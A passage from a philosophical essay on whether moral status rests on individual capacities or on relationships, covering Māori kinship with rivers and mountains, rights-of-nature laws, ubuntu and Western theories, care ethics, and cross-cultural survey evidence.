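Bird-David's account of the Nayaka is more thoroughly relational than Hallowell's account. Unlike Metz's theory, it requires an actual relationship, so as a theory of moral status it would leave out distant strangers. But she offers it as an account of how the Nayaka know the world, and she doesn't report whether they thought anyone could wrong an elephant that had never come near them.

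### Māori whakapapa

For many Māori, *whakapapa* (genealogy) connects people with land and water as well as with human ancestors. The people of the Whanganui River, in New Zealand's North Island, express this connection in the saying "I am the River and the River is me." The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* includes this saying among the river's "intrinsic values", with the explanation that the local *iwi* (peoples) and *hapū* (smaller kin groups) have an inalienable connection with the river and a responsibility for its health.

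The Whanganui River sustains the Whanganui iwi, and they care for it in return. *Ruruku Whakatupua Te Mana o Te Awa Tupua*, the agreement between the iwi and the Crown, describes a natural law that binds the river and the people to each other.

The iwi of Taranaki, on the west coast of New Zealand's North Island, describe their mountains as "personified ancestors" and the embodiment of whakapapa. In a report on Scoop, a New Zealand news site, a speaker compares learning about the mountain to getting to know one's grandparents, saying that both help people to care.

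Among the Nayaka, a stone becomes kin when someone encounters it and shares with it, but the iwi (tribes) of Taranaki are kin to their mountains by descent. In 1865 the Crown confiscated Taranaki Maunga (*maunga* means mountain) with 1.2 million acres of land. In New Zealand's *Taranaki Maunga Collective Redress Act 2025*, the Crown acknowledges that this "severed relationships of care" that local people had kept up for centuries. In the same law, the iwi state that the mountains remain their ancestors. The confiscation interrupted the people's care for the mountains, but it didn't change the genealogy that made them responsible for that care.

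These texts come from political settlements, so they don't show what every Māori person believes. But the iwi negotiated them, and the statement about the Taranaki mountains is the iwi's own.

### What the laws grant

In 2008 Ecuador became the first country to give nature rights in its constitution. New Zealand has since made a river and a group of mountains into legal persons.

| Law | Who or what holds the rights | What the law grants | Who can act for the holder |
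|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador's constitution, 2008 | Nature, or Pachamama (the Andean Mother Earth) | Respect for its existence and natural cycles, and restoration after damage | Any person, community, people or nation |
| Te Awa Tupua Act, 2017 | The Whanganui River, from the mountains to the sea | The rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person | Two people, an iwi nominee and a Crown nominee |
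| Taranaki Maunga Act, 2025 | Taranaki Maunga and its surrounding peaks | The rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person | A body made up equally of iwi and Crown appointees |

The preamble to Ecuador's constitution commits the country to *buen vivir*, or "good living", the Spanish term for the Kichwa *sumak kawsay*. In this tradition, living well means living in community and in harmony with nature. Metz observes that writers in the tradition often give moral status to the Earth as a whole, whereas the land ethic gives it to particular ecosystems. This may be a form of holism, but people who think of Pachamama as their mother may regard her as a single being rather than a group.

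New Zealand's Act on the Whanganui River requires officials whose decisions affect the river to take its status and values into account. It also gives the river ownership of the parts of its bed that used to belong to the Crown. But the Act does not give the river a specific right to flow or to be clean. It generally leaves private property rights as they were and doesn't affect anyone's rights to water or fish.

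The 2025 law names the Taranaki peaks Te Kāhui Tupua. Ngāti Mutunga's *Te Ture Whakatupua mō Te Kāhui Tupua and Taranaki Maunga* (2025), a set of questions and answers from one of the eight iwi involved, explains that appointees of the iwi and the Crown will provide the mountains' "human face and voice". According to RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, Te Kāhui Tupua can own property, including the surrounding national park, and can be defended in court.

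### Legal personality and moral status

A legal person is anything that can hold rights and duties in law. Community Law's *Legal personality for maunga, awa and other natural features of the land* compares rivers and mountains that are legal persons with a registered company, whose legal identity is separate from that of its shareholders. A company can own land and go to court without having moral status, and someone who kicks a stray dog may well wrong it even though the dog is not a legal person. Parliament could therefore make a river a legal person without settling whether it has moral status.

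Community Law explains that legal personality is meant to let iwi protect their ancestors, so it is partly a means of respecting the iwi. But in recognising Te Awa Tupua, Parliament also described the Whanganui River as "an indivisible and living whole" with physical and metaphysical elements. The Māori Law Review (2016) noted, when the Act was still a bill, that this recognition is a separate step from declaring Te Awa Tupua a legal person.

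Some supporters care more about such recognition than about the power to sue. When the Taranaki law passed, the Māori politician Debbie Ngarewa-Packer welcomed it as an acknowledgement that the mountain is a living ancestor (*Taranaki Maunga Granted Legal Personhood*, Scoop). Calling the mountain an ancestor is closer to a claim about moral status, but it doesn't explain what people owe to someone else's ancestor.

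Other writers doubt that such laws express Indigenous thought well. The political theorist Mihnea Tănăsescu compared Ecuador's constitution with New Zealand's 2014 law on Te Urewera, a forested region that became a legal person before the Whanganui River did. He argued that Indigenous peoples have mostly used legal rights for nature strategically, and that these rights do not directly translate their philosophies. He also warned that legal personality could restrict what Indigenous peoples can demand. Reynecke similarly argues that legal personality allowed the Crown in New Zealand to avoid confronting Māori claims to power, property and sovereignty, and calls the Whanganui law a "hollow framework".

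Ecuador's constitution illustrates the problem of translating kinship into law. It gives nature the same rights everywhere, and anyone may ask the authorities to enforce them, whereas the Whanganui saying is about one river and the people who belong to it. This difference doesn't show that the kinship view is mistaken, but the critics are right that these laws are a poor guide to what that view implies about moral status.

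### Whether anyone can wrong a river

According to the introduction to New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill*, the iwi's grievances included the removal of minerals from the river and the diversion of its headwaters for hydroelectric power. Diverting a river can harm people and fish, but for Singer, nobody can wrong the river itself, because it has no point of view and therefore no interests. The resulting Act requires the river's representatives to act in its "interests", but this need not imply that the river has a point of view, since company directors also act in the interests of a company.

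This objection doesn't work in the same way against the Ojibwe and Nayaka accounts. A stone that listens and answers would have a point of view, so a critic has to deny that it does these things. Some Māori might likewise reply that the river is alive in a sense that science doesn't capture. They and the critic would then disagree about what a river is, and the critic can reasonably ask for evidence.

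A defender can instead accept that the river has no interests and argue that kinship doesn't depend on them. A woman doesn't check whether her grandfather has interests before she counts him as family, and she may feel she owes him respect long after his death. But he had interests and wishes while he was alive, and it is natural to think she is respecting those. An uncontroversial example of a duty to a relative who never had interests or wishes is much harder to find.

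Kinship also gives relatives stronger reasons than it gives strangers. Suppose a tourist empties a drum of poison into the Whanganui River. If the river has a moral claim because it is an ancestor of the local people, the tourist seems to wrong them and not the river. A defender of the kinship account could reply that everyone is related to the river, since many Māori traditions trace all things back to the sky father and the earth mother. But then the tourist would also be related to every pebble and weed, and kinship alone wouldn't explain why poisoning the river is worse than crushing a weed.

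The Whanganui saying suggests another reply, that the people and the river are not separate parties. The preamble to New Zealand's *Waikato-Tainui Raupatu Claims (Waikato River) Settlement Act 2010* similarly states, in Māori, that the Waikato people and their river can't be separated. If the river is a whole that includes its communities, it has members with interests, and harm to the water may harm all of them. This helps explain why losing a river can be so much worse for these communities than losing a resource.

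The difficulty is that all the interests at stake seem to be people's. If everyone left the valley and every animal died, it is unclear why poisoning the river would still wrong anyone. Defenders who think it would can't rely on the interests of former residents.

Practices of apology and repair may be better evidence that the river itself can be wronged, since an apology normally has to be made to someone. Ojibwe hunters apologised to bears, and the Nayaka apologised to devaru. But a bear can suffer, and the devaru answered through men in trance, so neither case shows that people can wrong something without interests. The Bulsa ritual of "drinking the earth" is a closer parallel to repairing a wrong done to a river. The Crown's apologies in New Zealand support the argument less, because the Crown addressed them to the iwi and not to the river or the mountain.

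Such practices show whom people believe they have wronged, but that belief could be mistaken, as when someone bumps into a chair in the dark and apologises to it.

Ecuador's constitution comes closer to treating nature as the injured party. Article 72 gives nature a right to restoration, separate from the compensation owed to people who depend on the damaged land or water, so a polluter who had paid every villager in full could still have to clean up the river. This separate duty does not by itself show that the river was wronged. A law could also require an arsonist to rebuild a cathedral after compensating the congregation, and few people would conclude that he had wronged the building itself.

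## Whether the West is individualist and other traditions relational

Critics who call the usual criteria Western normally contrast an individualist West with traditions that tie moral status to relationships. Several of the traditions described so far don't fit this contrast. Jains believe that every living being has a self of its own, Gyekye thought people have worth because each carries a spark of the divine, and Xunzi set humans apart from animals by a trait. The Western side of the contrast is also doubtful, since some Western philosophers base moral status on relationships. Surveys have also found smaller differences between Westerners and other people than the contrast implies.

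### Kant, utilitarianism and ubuntu

Metz says at the start of his book that the main Western moral theories share an individualist claim, and that a relational theory can fill the gaps they leave. Andanda and Düwell think this misdescribes both Kantians and utilitarians. On their reading, a Kantian begins by asking what she must accept once she thinks of herself as someone who acts for reasons. By thinking about herself, she finds that she, like everyone else, is vulnerable, makes mistakes and pursues goals.

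Kant thought that the *sensus communis*, a sense that people share, depended on thinking for oneself, thinking from everyone else's position and thinking consistently. Andanda and Düwell conclude that he saw community as something people bring about by using their understanding, not just as a fact about how they live. For utilitarianism, they cite the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wanted people to judge actions "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". Someone who follows Sidgwick gives her own happiness no more weight than a stranger's, which is hardly individualist in the everyday sense.

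These are good reasons to reject the caricature of Western ethics as selfish, but they don't refute Metz's claim about moral status. A Kantian can value community and still hold that each person has dignity because she can reason. Sidgwick's impartial observer adds up the happiness of individuals, each of whom counts because she can be happy. Andanda and Düwell also suggest that Kantians could take account of animals' interests, since animals are vulnerable and strive for ends too. That would protect many more beings than Kant did, but still because of each being's own characteristics.

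Andanda and Düwell's objection to how Metz compares traditions is more damaging. Kant and Sidgwick wrote their theories down, but accounts of ubuntu, a southern African ideal of humaneness towards others, are mostly recent reconstructions of unwritten traditions, often by writers who had Western theories in mind. The opposition between liberals and communitarians comes from twentieth-century American debates, and Andanda and Düwell doubt that it fits Europe, let alone Africa. If writers reconstructed African ethics partly by contrasting it with Kant's, we should expect the two to look different.

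One source they quote shows how hard it can be to classify a text as individualist or relational. In 1995, when South Africa's Constitutional Court struck down the death penalty, Justice Pius Langa described ubuntu as recognising that a human being is "entitled to unconditional respect, dignity, value and acceptance". A Kantian could have written that, but would not have added, as Langa did, that the respect is due from the members of the community to which the person happens to belong.

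Metz replies that his labels mark only what is prominent in a tradition. He is happy for Andanda and Düwell to look for common ground, but thinks it will often be too general to settle anything. Every long-standing tradition seems to have a version of the golden rule, but a doctor can't use it to decide who should get the last dose of a drug. Many traditions value human dignity, but whether euthanasia can respect it depends on whether people have it because they are living human beings, because they are autonomous, or because they can love and be loved.

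Metz is right that the differences matter, but his reply also makes the contrast more modest. *Relational Moral Philosophy Needs Relational Moral Psychology*, Calcott and Earp's review of his book, quotes his explanation that he draws on judgements found more often in English-language writing on African ethics since independence than in writing on Western ethics. This compares two modern bodies of academic work, and it could be accurate even if ordinary people in Accra and Amsterdam held much the same views about who can be wronged.

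### Noddings on care

Metz accepts that the ethics of care is a Western tradition that puts relationships first. Noddings gave an early and influential version in her book *Caring* (1984). She describes care as a relation between two parties. The carer attends closely to what the other needs and feels moved to act on it. The relation is complete only when the other receives the care and responds. A baby may respond by stopping crying and smiling, and a pupil by going back to her work with more energy, even if neither expresses gratitude.

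Noddings distinguishes natural from ethical caring. A father who gets up for his crying baby because he wants to comfort her is caring naturally. On a night when he would rather stay in bed, he may get up because he remembers what it is like to care and be cared for, and wants to remain someone who cares. For Noddings, moral obligation arises from this effort, which she calls ethical caring.

Noddings limits the obligation to care by asking whether the two parties have, or could have, a present relation, and whether it could grow. A stranger who turns up at the door therefore has a claim on whoever opens it. But she concluded that she had no obligation to care for starving children in Africa, because she couldn't complete that relation without abandoning people who already depended on her. She similarly thought that a person could owe care to a cat that had come to live with them but not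 to a rat in the barn, although she would not have tortured the rat.

Noddings's view differs from Menkiti's account of personhood, because a newborn has a claim on Noddings's carer once the carer meets her and gets a response, even if the newborn has no name, role or good character. In later work, Noddings gave more importance to "caring about" distant people, which she saw as a source of our sense of justice.

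### Kittay on her daughter

Kittay's daughter Sesha has very severe cognitive and physical disabilities. She can't speak or look after herself, but she loves music and returns the affection of people she knows. McMahan and Singer have compared the capacities of people with the most severe impairments to those of animals. Kittay answered them in a 2005 article, "At the Margins of Moral Personhood", and again at a 2008 conference in New York where both men spoke. She argued that philosophers who use disabled people as examples have a duty to find out what those people are like and to admit how much they don't know.

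Eva Kittay's account starts from the family. Her daughter Sesha's place in it never depended on how intelligent she was, and a child whose parents learn that she will never reason is no less their child. Kittay thinks that being human is a similar kind of membership, but McMahan rejects the comparison.

Kittay has another argument that depends less on the comparison. Everyone, she says, is "some mother's child". Nobody survives infancy unless someone does the work of a mother, and that person needs doctors, teachers and neighbours to treat the child as someone who matters. If they regard the child as worthless, they make the carer's work impossible and treat the carer as less than their equal. Kittay infers that a society can't respect the people who care for dependants unless it also recognises the dependants' worth.

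A critic could object that this turns duties to Sesha into duties to her mother. Kittay can reply that a mother is asking others to see that her child matters, not to spare her own feelings. That seems true to what mothers want, but it assumes that the child matters without explaining why.

The Bulsa word *nurbiik*, "son or daughter of a person", expresses nearly the same thought as Kittay's phrase. Kittay reached it by reflecting on care and disability in the United States, so the idea is not unique to Africa. It raises the same difficulty in both places, because having a mother does not distinguish humans from pigs.

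### Crary and Diamond on human beings

Crary criticizes capacity-based theories on different grounds. Monsó and Grimm trace her 2010 critique of moral individualism to "Eating Meat and Eating People", a 1978 paper by the American philosopher Cora Diamond. Crary and Diamond both draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who distrusted attempts to reduce ethics to a theory.

According to Crary, moral individualists have to say that a severe cognitive impairment weakens a person's claim on others. She thinks this conflicts with ordinary morality, because people usually believe that someone so vulnerable deserves special care. Someone who bases moral status on capacities could answer that vulnerable people need more help, whatever their moral status. But that wouldn't explain why most people also think killing them is as wrong as killing anyone else.

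Diamond points out that many people would see nothing wrong in eating a cow killed by lightning but would be horrified at the thought of eating a man who died the same way, even though neither corpse can suffer or reason. In her view, people learn what a human being is through practices such as refusing to eat the dead, naming babies and holding funerals, and the refusal does not come from respect for the dead man's interests. She thinks animal advocates would do better to enrich the way people see animals, for example through literature, than to argue that being human is morally irrelevant.

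Singer could call the refusal a taboo, and some anthropological evidence supports him. The Wari' of western Brazil ate their dead until the 1960s, and told the anthropologist Beth Conklin that they did so out of compassion for the dead and the bereaved. They would not have agreed that a human being is by definition something not to be eaten. Diamond could fairly reply that the Wari' ate their dead with grief and ceremony, which was not how they ate game.

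Monsó and Grimm think the critique succeeds mainly against theories that reduce everything morally important to pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences. Crary herself later accepted an "alternative" moral individualism. She doesn't replace capacities with kinship or community, so her work shows that Western philosophers have had more options than the two in the usual contrast.

### Stereotypes of East and West

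The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has argued that such contrasts come from selective reading. He made this argument in the 1990s in response to politicians who defended authoritarian government by appealing to "Asian values". Sen observed that about 60% of the world's population lives in Asia, so it would be surprising if they all shared a set of values. The Indian emperor Ashoka had edicts supporting religious tolerance carved in stone in the third century BC. The Mughal emperor Akbar promoted tolerance in the 1590s, when the Inquisition was still burning heretics in Europe. Sen also thought that Plato and Augustine favoured order and discipline as much as Confucius did.

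The same kind of selection could reverse the contrast over moral status, with Noddings and Kittay representing the West and the Jains and Xunzi representing other traditions.

Jing-Bao Nie, a Chinese-born bioethicist who works in New Zealand, questions the common claim that Confucian family values explain why doctors in China tell relatives, and not the patient, that an illness is fatal. Nie found that famous doctors in earlier periods of Chinese history had told patients plainly that they would die, and that most Chinese people today say they would want to know. Western doctors used to conceal such news too. In a 1961 survey at a Chicago hospital, about 90% of doctors said they usually didn't tell patients that they had cancer. The difference between Chinese and Western practice seemed ancient but may have lasted only a few decades. Fox and Swazey contrasted American and Chinese medicine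 during those decades.

Sen was writing about liberty and Nie about medical practice, so neither shows that the contrast over moral status is false. Molefe (2017), in *Individualism in African Moral Cultures*, challenges it more directly. He defines individualism as the view that morality ultimately depends on some property of the individual, such as a soul or welfare, and denies that African and Western ethics are opposed on this point. According to Andanda and Düwell, his evidence comes from the ideas of personhood and dignity. This evidence is persuasive up to a point, because a good character belongs to the person who has it, even if she could develop it only among others, and many African thinkers trace dignity to a soul or vital force that each human being has.

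Relational ideas have also appeared in Western political thought. Gädeke (2019), in *Relational normative thought in Ubuntu and Neo-republicanism*, begins from the common claim that Western philosophy is individualist and African philosophy collectivist. Neo-republicans such as Philip Pettit think that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. On this view, a slave whose kind master never interferes with her is still unfree because of the relation between them. But a relational account of freedom doesn't require a relational account of moral status. A neo-republican could think, for example, that the slave deserves freedom because she can reason.

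### Whether the bounded person is a Western idea

Anthropologists have had a similar dispute about the self. In 1974, the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz described the Western conception of the person as a bounded, unique centre of awareness and action, set apart from other people and nature. He called it "a rather peculiar idea within the context of the world's cultures". He based this on fieldwork in Java, Bali and Morocco. The Balinese, for example, had elaborate systems of names and titles that identified people by birth order, rank or parenthood. Geertz compared these positions to parts in a play, which remain when the actors change.

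Melford Spiro, another American anthropologist, answered in 1993 that public symbols and ideals are poor evidence of how people think of themselves. His main example came from his fieldwork in Burma, where Buddhists officially hold that nobody has a lasting self. The villagers he knew nevertheless believed firmly in a soul, and they gave to monasteries hoping to enjoy a better life after rebirth. The doctrine was a poor guide to their beliefs, just as David Hume's failure to find a self when he looked inward does not show that eighteenth-century Scots thought they had none.

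The French anthropologist Marcel Mauss had taken a position between these two in 1938. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, he thought that something like a self exists everywhere but that people don't always express it with words like "me" or "I".

Spiro's objection applies well beyond Burma. Much of the evidence for relational accounts of the person comes from proverbs, grammar and funeral customs, none of which directly shows what the people who use them believe. The objection also applies to the West, where praise for self-reliance doesn't prove that people see themselves as unconnected to their families. It is less of a problem for claims about philosophical traditions, because those claims describe the ideals that philosophers defend.

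### How individualist Americans are

Psychologists have tried to measure individualism by asking people how far they agree with statements about themselves. In 2002, Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, in *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism*, combined 83 studies that compared people in the United States or Canada with people elsewhere, or compared ethnic groups within the United States. More than 80% of the studies used undergraduates. For each comparison, they divided the difference between the average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' scores vary. They called results below 0.4 small, those from 0.4 to 0.7 moderate and higher ones large.

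| Region | How much more individualist North Americans were |
|---|---|
| Other English-speaking countries | No difference |
| Western and Central Europe | Small |
| East Asia | Moderate |
| Africa | Moderate |
| Middle East | Moderate |
| Other Asian countries, such as India | Small |
| Latin America | No difference |

Groups that differ moderately on average still overlap a great deal. If two groups' averages differ by half a standard deviation and their scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the higher-scoring group will outscore a randomly chosen member of the other only about 64% of the time.

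The details fit the usual contrast even less well. Americans and Japanese people differed little in individualism, and Puerto Ricans scored higher than Americans. White Americans were no more individualist than Black or Latino Americans. They also scored no lower than Japanese or Korean people on collectivism, which the researchers treated as a separate scale. Among the Asian groups, only the Chinese differed greatly from them on both scales. Oyserman and colleagues still conclude that white Americans are on the whole more individualist and less collectivist than others, which partly supports Henrich's description of WEIRD people.

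Results also varied so much within each region that the researchers warned against applying the regional figures to whole populations. In *Using Individualism and Collectivism to Compare Cultures*, Fiske (2002) pointed out that small changes in the questions or samples produced very different results, and took this as a reason to doubt whether individualism and collectivism are valid categories at all.

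These studies provide little evidence about moral status, mainly because of the questions they used. Typical items on individualism were "I tend to do my own thing" and "I like my privacy". Items on collectivism covered, for instance, whether someone would help a relative in financial difficulty. Such items measure how much people value independence and feel obliged to their own groups, which is separate from individualism about moral status.

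Americans also follow relational norms in much of their lives. Calcott and Earp describe the work of the psychologist Margaret Clark, who has studied since the 1970s how people give and receive benefits. Friends and relatives normally help each other according to need, without keeping accounts, which is why people take the price tag off a present, whereas customers and tradesmen keep track. In experiments published in 1979, Clark and Judson Mills found that people who had done someone a favour liked that person more for repaying it promptly if they wanted an exchange relationship, but less if they wanted a closer one. Calcott and Earp conclude that many of the intuitions on which Metz relies are common in Western populations too.

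### Which beings people care about

*Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2022) asked directly about moral concern, surveying 6,665 people at universities in 36 countries, including China, Japan, Nigeria, Uganda, Peru and the United States. Each participant placed 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, criminals, animals and plants, inside or outside a set of concentric circles. An entity scored three points in the innermost circle and none outside all the circles, so totals could range from 0 to 90.

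The average score was about 46, and participants' countries accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 13 points, so national averages would typically have differed by only two or three points. If people in some parts of the world had much wider moral circles than people in others, this survey should have shown some sign of it.

The study may have understated the differences, because its participants were mostly students, with an average age under 22, and richer countries were over-represented. A student in Kampala may have more in common with one in Melbourne than with a farmer in her grandparents' village. The total scores also don't show which beings people included. Someone who cared deeply about foreigners and not at all about animals could get the same score as someone with the opposite priorities, a limitation that Kirkland and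 colleagues acknowledge.

The Moral Machine, a much larger experiment, did compare particular kinds of beings. Its website, whose results Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, collected almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Overall, visitors strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one.

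Awad and colleagues sorted 130 of the countries into three clusters with similar preferences. The preference for saving the young was weaker in the cluster that included China and Japan. The preference for saving humans over pets was weaker in a cluster made up largely of Latin American countries, which also included France. So on the question closest to moral status, the results don't split neatly between Western and non-Western countries. The participants were volunteers, disproportionately young men with internet access, and they didn't necessarily think the beings they chose to save had higher moral status.

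Studies of how people think about minds are also relevant, because many criteria for moral status are mental capacities. One team asked 711 adults and 693 children in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu whether various beings could do things like get hungry, remember or feel love. In all five countries, people who attributed one kind of thinking to a being tended to attribute other kinds to it too, and these abilities formed a separate group from bodily sensations such as hunger. The distinction between thinking and feeling, which divides Kantians from utilitarians, therefore seems familiar well outside Europe.

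Societies differed more in how they classified social emotions such as love. Some grouped them with the body, some with the mind, and others treated them as a separate group. Metz bases full moral status on the capacity to love and be loved, so his criterion may depend on something that different societies understand differently.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children's Minds Grow* reports a similar result about development. People in six countries agreed that children can perceive things before they can reflect on or evaluate them. One of the researchers, Meng, cautioned that nobody knows whether this view is universal. If it is, people everywhere may accept that a newborn can't yet reason, but they could still disagree about whether that makes killing her less wrong.

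None of these surveys and experiments measured what people think gives a being moral status. Kirkland and colleagues measured how widely people extend their concern, the Moral Machine measured whom people would save, and the studies of minds measured which capacities people attribute to which beings. A Kenyan student who put a chimpanzee in her innermost circle because it can suffer would get the same three points as one who did so because she thought of it as kin. To distinguish between such reasons, researchers could describe imaginary creatures that differ in one respect at a time, such as whether they feel pain, can reason or belong to a human community, and ask people in many societies whether anyone could wrong these creatures.

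## Whether a criterion's origin counts against it

Even if historians proved that only Europeans had ever based moral status on reason, and psychologists proved that only Westerners find this natural, that would not show that reason is the wrong criterion. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are not a reliable way to learn chemistry, but benzene does have a ring structure. Someone who rejects a claim because of where it came from, without looking at the reasons for and against it, commits what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

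### Origin and merit in African bioethics

Some African philosophers have warned against this fallacy. Several bioethicists have called for an "African bioethics" based on African traditions, partly to resist principles exported by American and European institutions. In *Decolonizing Bioethics in Africa*, Fayemi and Macaulay-Adeyelure (2016) argue that these bioethicists assume an idea's origin makes it good or bad, which they call a non sequitur. They also cite the Nigerian philosopher Segun Gbadegesin, who argued that even if bioethics began in the West, the problems it deals with, such as the abuse of people in medical experiments, arise everywhere.

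Fayemi and Macaulay-Adeyelure think foreign training and funding have made Western bioethics an "unintended imperialist project" in Africa. Someone could agree and still think its principles are true. But Fayemi and Macaulay-Adeyelure may be unfair to their opponents. The Cameroonian philosopher Godfrey Tangwa, for example, wrote that Western ways of thinking shouldn't spread along with Western technology. He may have been complaining that outsiders impose their ideas on Africans, which would be a reasonable complaint even if the ideas were right.

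The Ugandan philosopher Barugahare (2018), in *African bioethics*, agrees that neither a principle's birthplace nor its author decides its merit. He objects to writers who urge Africans to be suspicious of foreign principles but don't ask them to scrutinise indigenous ones equally. Other writers reject Western research ethics because Western researchers have broken its rules in Africa, but he answers that this is a reason to enforce the rules. He adds that Westerners drew up many of the rules in response to Western abuses, including Nazi experiments on prisoners and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. That origin, however honourable, doesn't show that the rules are right either.

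Barugahare would judge a principle mainly by whether it leads to morally justifiable conduct and whether the society concerned accepts it. These tests suit hospital rules better than criteria for moral status. A society may accept a criterion that excludes a minority it despises. And judging whether conduct towards a being is justifiable requires some view about what others owe it.

In *Glocalization of bioethics*, Bhakuni (2022) rejects a related inference, "western, therefore, inapplicable in the east". She discusses an author who concluded that informed consent is a Western concept because researchers in poor countries had to go through village elders, husbands and corrupt officials to obtain it. These obstacles can make consent hard to get, but they don't determine whether researchers need it.

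### Debunking

A belief's origin can matter in another way. Someone who learns that her thermometer always reads 20 degrees should stop trusting it, even though the room may really be at 20 degrees. A debunking argument applies the same reasoning to a moral belief:

1. English-speaking philosophers find it obvious that moral status depends on an individual's mind because of a history that runs from Christian theology through Locke and Kant.
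2. That history would have made the criterion seem obvious whether or not it was true.
3. People shouldn't rely on the obviousness of a belief that would have seemed obvious either way.
4. Therefore these philosophers shouldn't rely on the obviousness of their criterion.

This argument avoids the genetic fallacy because its conclusion is only that the criterion has lost some support, not that it is false. Jecker and Chung come close to the argument when they use Rosemont's history of human rights to explain why claims about rights seem more obvious to some people than to others. Fayemi and Macaulay-Adeyelure quote a cruder version by Christy Rentmeester, who traces Western bioethics to the "objectifying tendencies" that also contributed to nineteenth-century racism, sexism and imperialism. They reply that she may have found only that these things arose in the same period.

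A defender of the usual criteria can answer that they rest on arguments anyone can examine, such as Korsgaard's and Singer's, and not on seeming obvious. A critic may suspect that the premises of those arguments seem obvious for the same historical reasons as the criteria do. But Bentham inherited the criterion of reason and rejected it, so Western history didn't determine what every Western philosopher would believe.

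Relational criteria are at least as easy to debunk. In a small community that depends on shared food and labour, parents have good reason to teach their children that ties to others matter above all, whether or not such ties give anyone moral status. The American philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection would have disposed people to favour their relatives whatever the moral truth was. Singer and the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have argued that impartial concern is harder to explain away, because evolution wouldn't have favoured it. But a critic could try to explain it away as a product of Christianity's influence.

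Beliefs that benefit the people who hold them deserve extra scrutiny in any tradition. The belief that animals are mere things has been convenient for people who eat them and experiment on them, and the belief that outsiders count for less has been convenient for insiders everywhere.

### Disagreement

If two equally careful surveyors measure a field and get different areas, neither should be as sure of her figure as she was before. An argument from disagreement treats philosophers like the surveyors:

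1. Thinkers in other traditions who are as competent as Western philosophers deny that moral status depends on an individual's own capacities.
2. Someone who learns that equally competent people disagree with her should become less confident.
3. Therefore Western philosophers who hold this view should become less confident of it.

Jecker and Chung supply part of the first premise when they ask people to treat members of other traditions as "epistemic equals", who are just as able to understand evidence and weigh arguments. They then ask people only to accept that their equals hold different values, not to become less confident.

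The surveyors were measuring the same field, but Menkiti and many Confucians may have been asking how someone becomes a good person. If so, they don't disagree with Kant about moral status. Some disagreements are real, such as the one between Atuire and Tooley over newborns. But disagreement is most worrying when both sides have considered the same arguments, and philosophers who neglect each other's traditions haven't done that. The disagreement gives them a reason to read more widely, but not yet a reason to give up their views.

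A relationalist who accepts the argument must also become less confident in her own criterion, since Kantians, utilitarians and Jains disagree with her. Western philosophers disagreed with each other long before they read any African philosophy, so a Kantian who was still certain after reading Bentham had already ignored one reason for doubt. If everyone became less confident, this would not favor any one criterion. People might then be more careful with any being that a serious criterion protects, though this could be very demanding, because the Jain criterion covers even plants such as ferns.

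### Excess credibility

Jecker and Chung's own argument is about fairness. Philosophers use "epistemic injustice" for wronging people as sources of knowledge, for example by believing a witness less because of her accent. Jecker and Chung think that international bioethics gives Western ideas more credibility than they have earned and East Asian ideas less. In outline, they argue:

1. Western and East Asian thinkers give different reasons for valuing foetuses, social robots and nature.
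2. It is unjust to write international guidelines that treat one set of values as universal and sideline the others.
3. Guidelines that include the values of many traditions avoid this injustice.
4. Therefore international guidelines on these subjects should include the values of many traditions.

It would be unjust for the people who write guidelines to refuse to consider Confucian views, but they could give those views a fair hearing and then reject them for good reasons. Jecker and Chung regard the rival conceptions of personhood as only prima facie equal, meaning equal until someone finds a reason to prefer one. That is a stronger reason to give Confucian views a fair hearing than to include them in the final text.

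The unfairness still matters to anyone who wants the truth, because we shouldn't trust a conclusion reached by considering only one side. Wareham, in *Exploring diverse ethics*, points out that the shortage of non-Western theories doesn't by itself justify giving them more emphasis, but he argues that it is a serious problem for both knowledge and ethics. Philosophers who have compared only Kant, Bentham and their successors may have found the best criterion, but they can't yet justify claiming that they have. This limited comparison is a better reason to doubt the usual criteria than their origin is. It counts less against relational criteria, which have not had too much attention.

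### Whose judgements a theory has to fit

Metz defends his theory partly by arguing that it fits what people already believe. In his 2011 article, he appeals to "widespread judgments", for example that a severely impaired human being has a higher moral status than an animal with the same internal properties, and that a newborn has a higher status than a late foetus. Singer rejects the first judgement, and anyone who thinks humans have full moral status from conception rejects the second.

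Futter (2016), in *Ethical Methodology in Metz’s Theory of Ubuntu*, found that Metz first built his theory of right action by starting from judgements that "most friends of ubuntu firmly hold". Metz divided these into judgements that Westerners share, such as that murder and rape are wrong, and judgements more common among Africans. Farland (2007), in *‘African Intuitions’ and Moral Theory*, doubted that they were suited to the role Metz gave them. One problem is that a theory designed to fit the beliefs of friends of ubuntu will naturally fit those beliefs better than Kant's theory does.

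In 2025 Metz said he aimed to find the theory that best explains the judgements that different philosophical traditions share, and that a good theory could correct some of those judgements. This approach is fairer, but shared judgements often don't help to choose between theories, because theories that disagree elsewhere can agree on them. Nearly every theory implies, for example, that murdering an ordinary adult is wrong.

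Metz also appeals to how "a global audience of contemporary philosophers" would judge. But philosophers in Lagos, Hong Kong and Boston have often read the same books. Fayemi and Macaulay-Adeyelure quote the critics De Vries and Rott, who compare bioethics training to missionary work because students from poorer countries learn "the language and the logic of Western bioethics" and then spread it at home. If De Vries and Rott are right, agreement among professionals may partly reflect a shared education.

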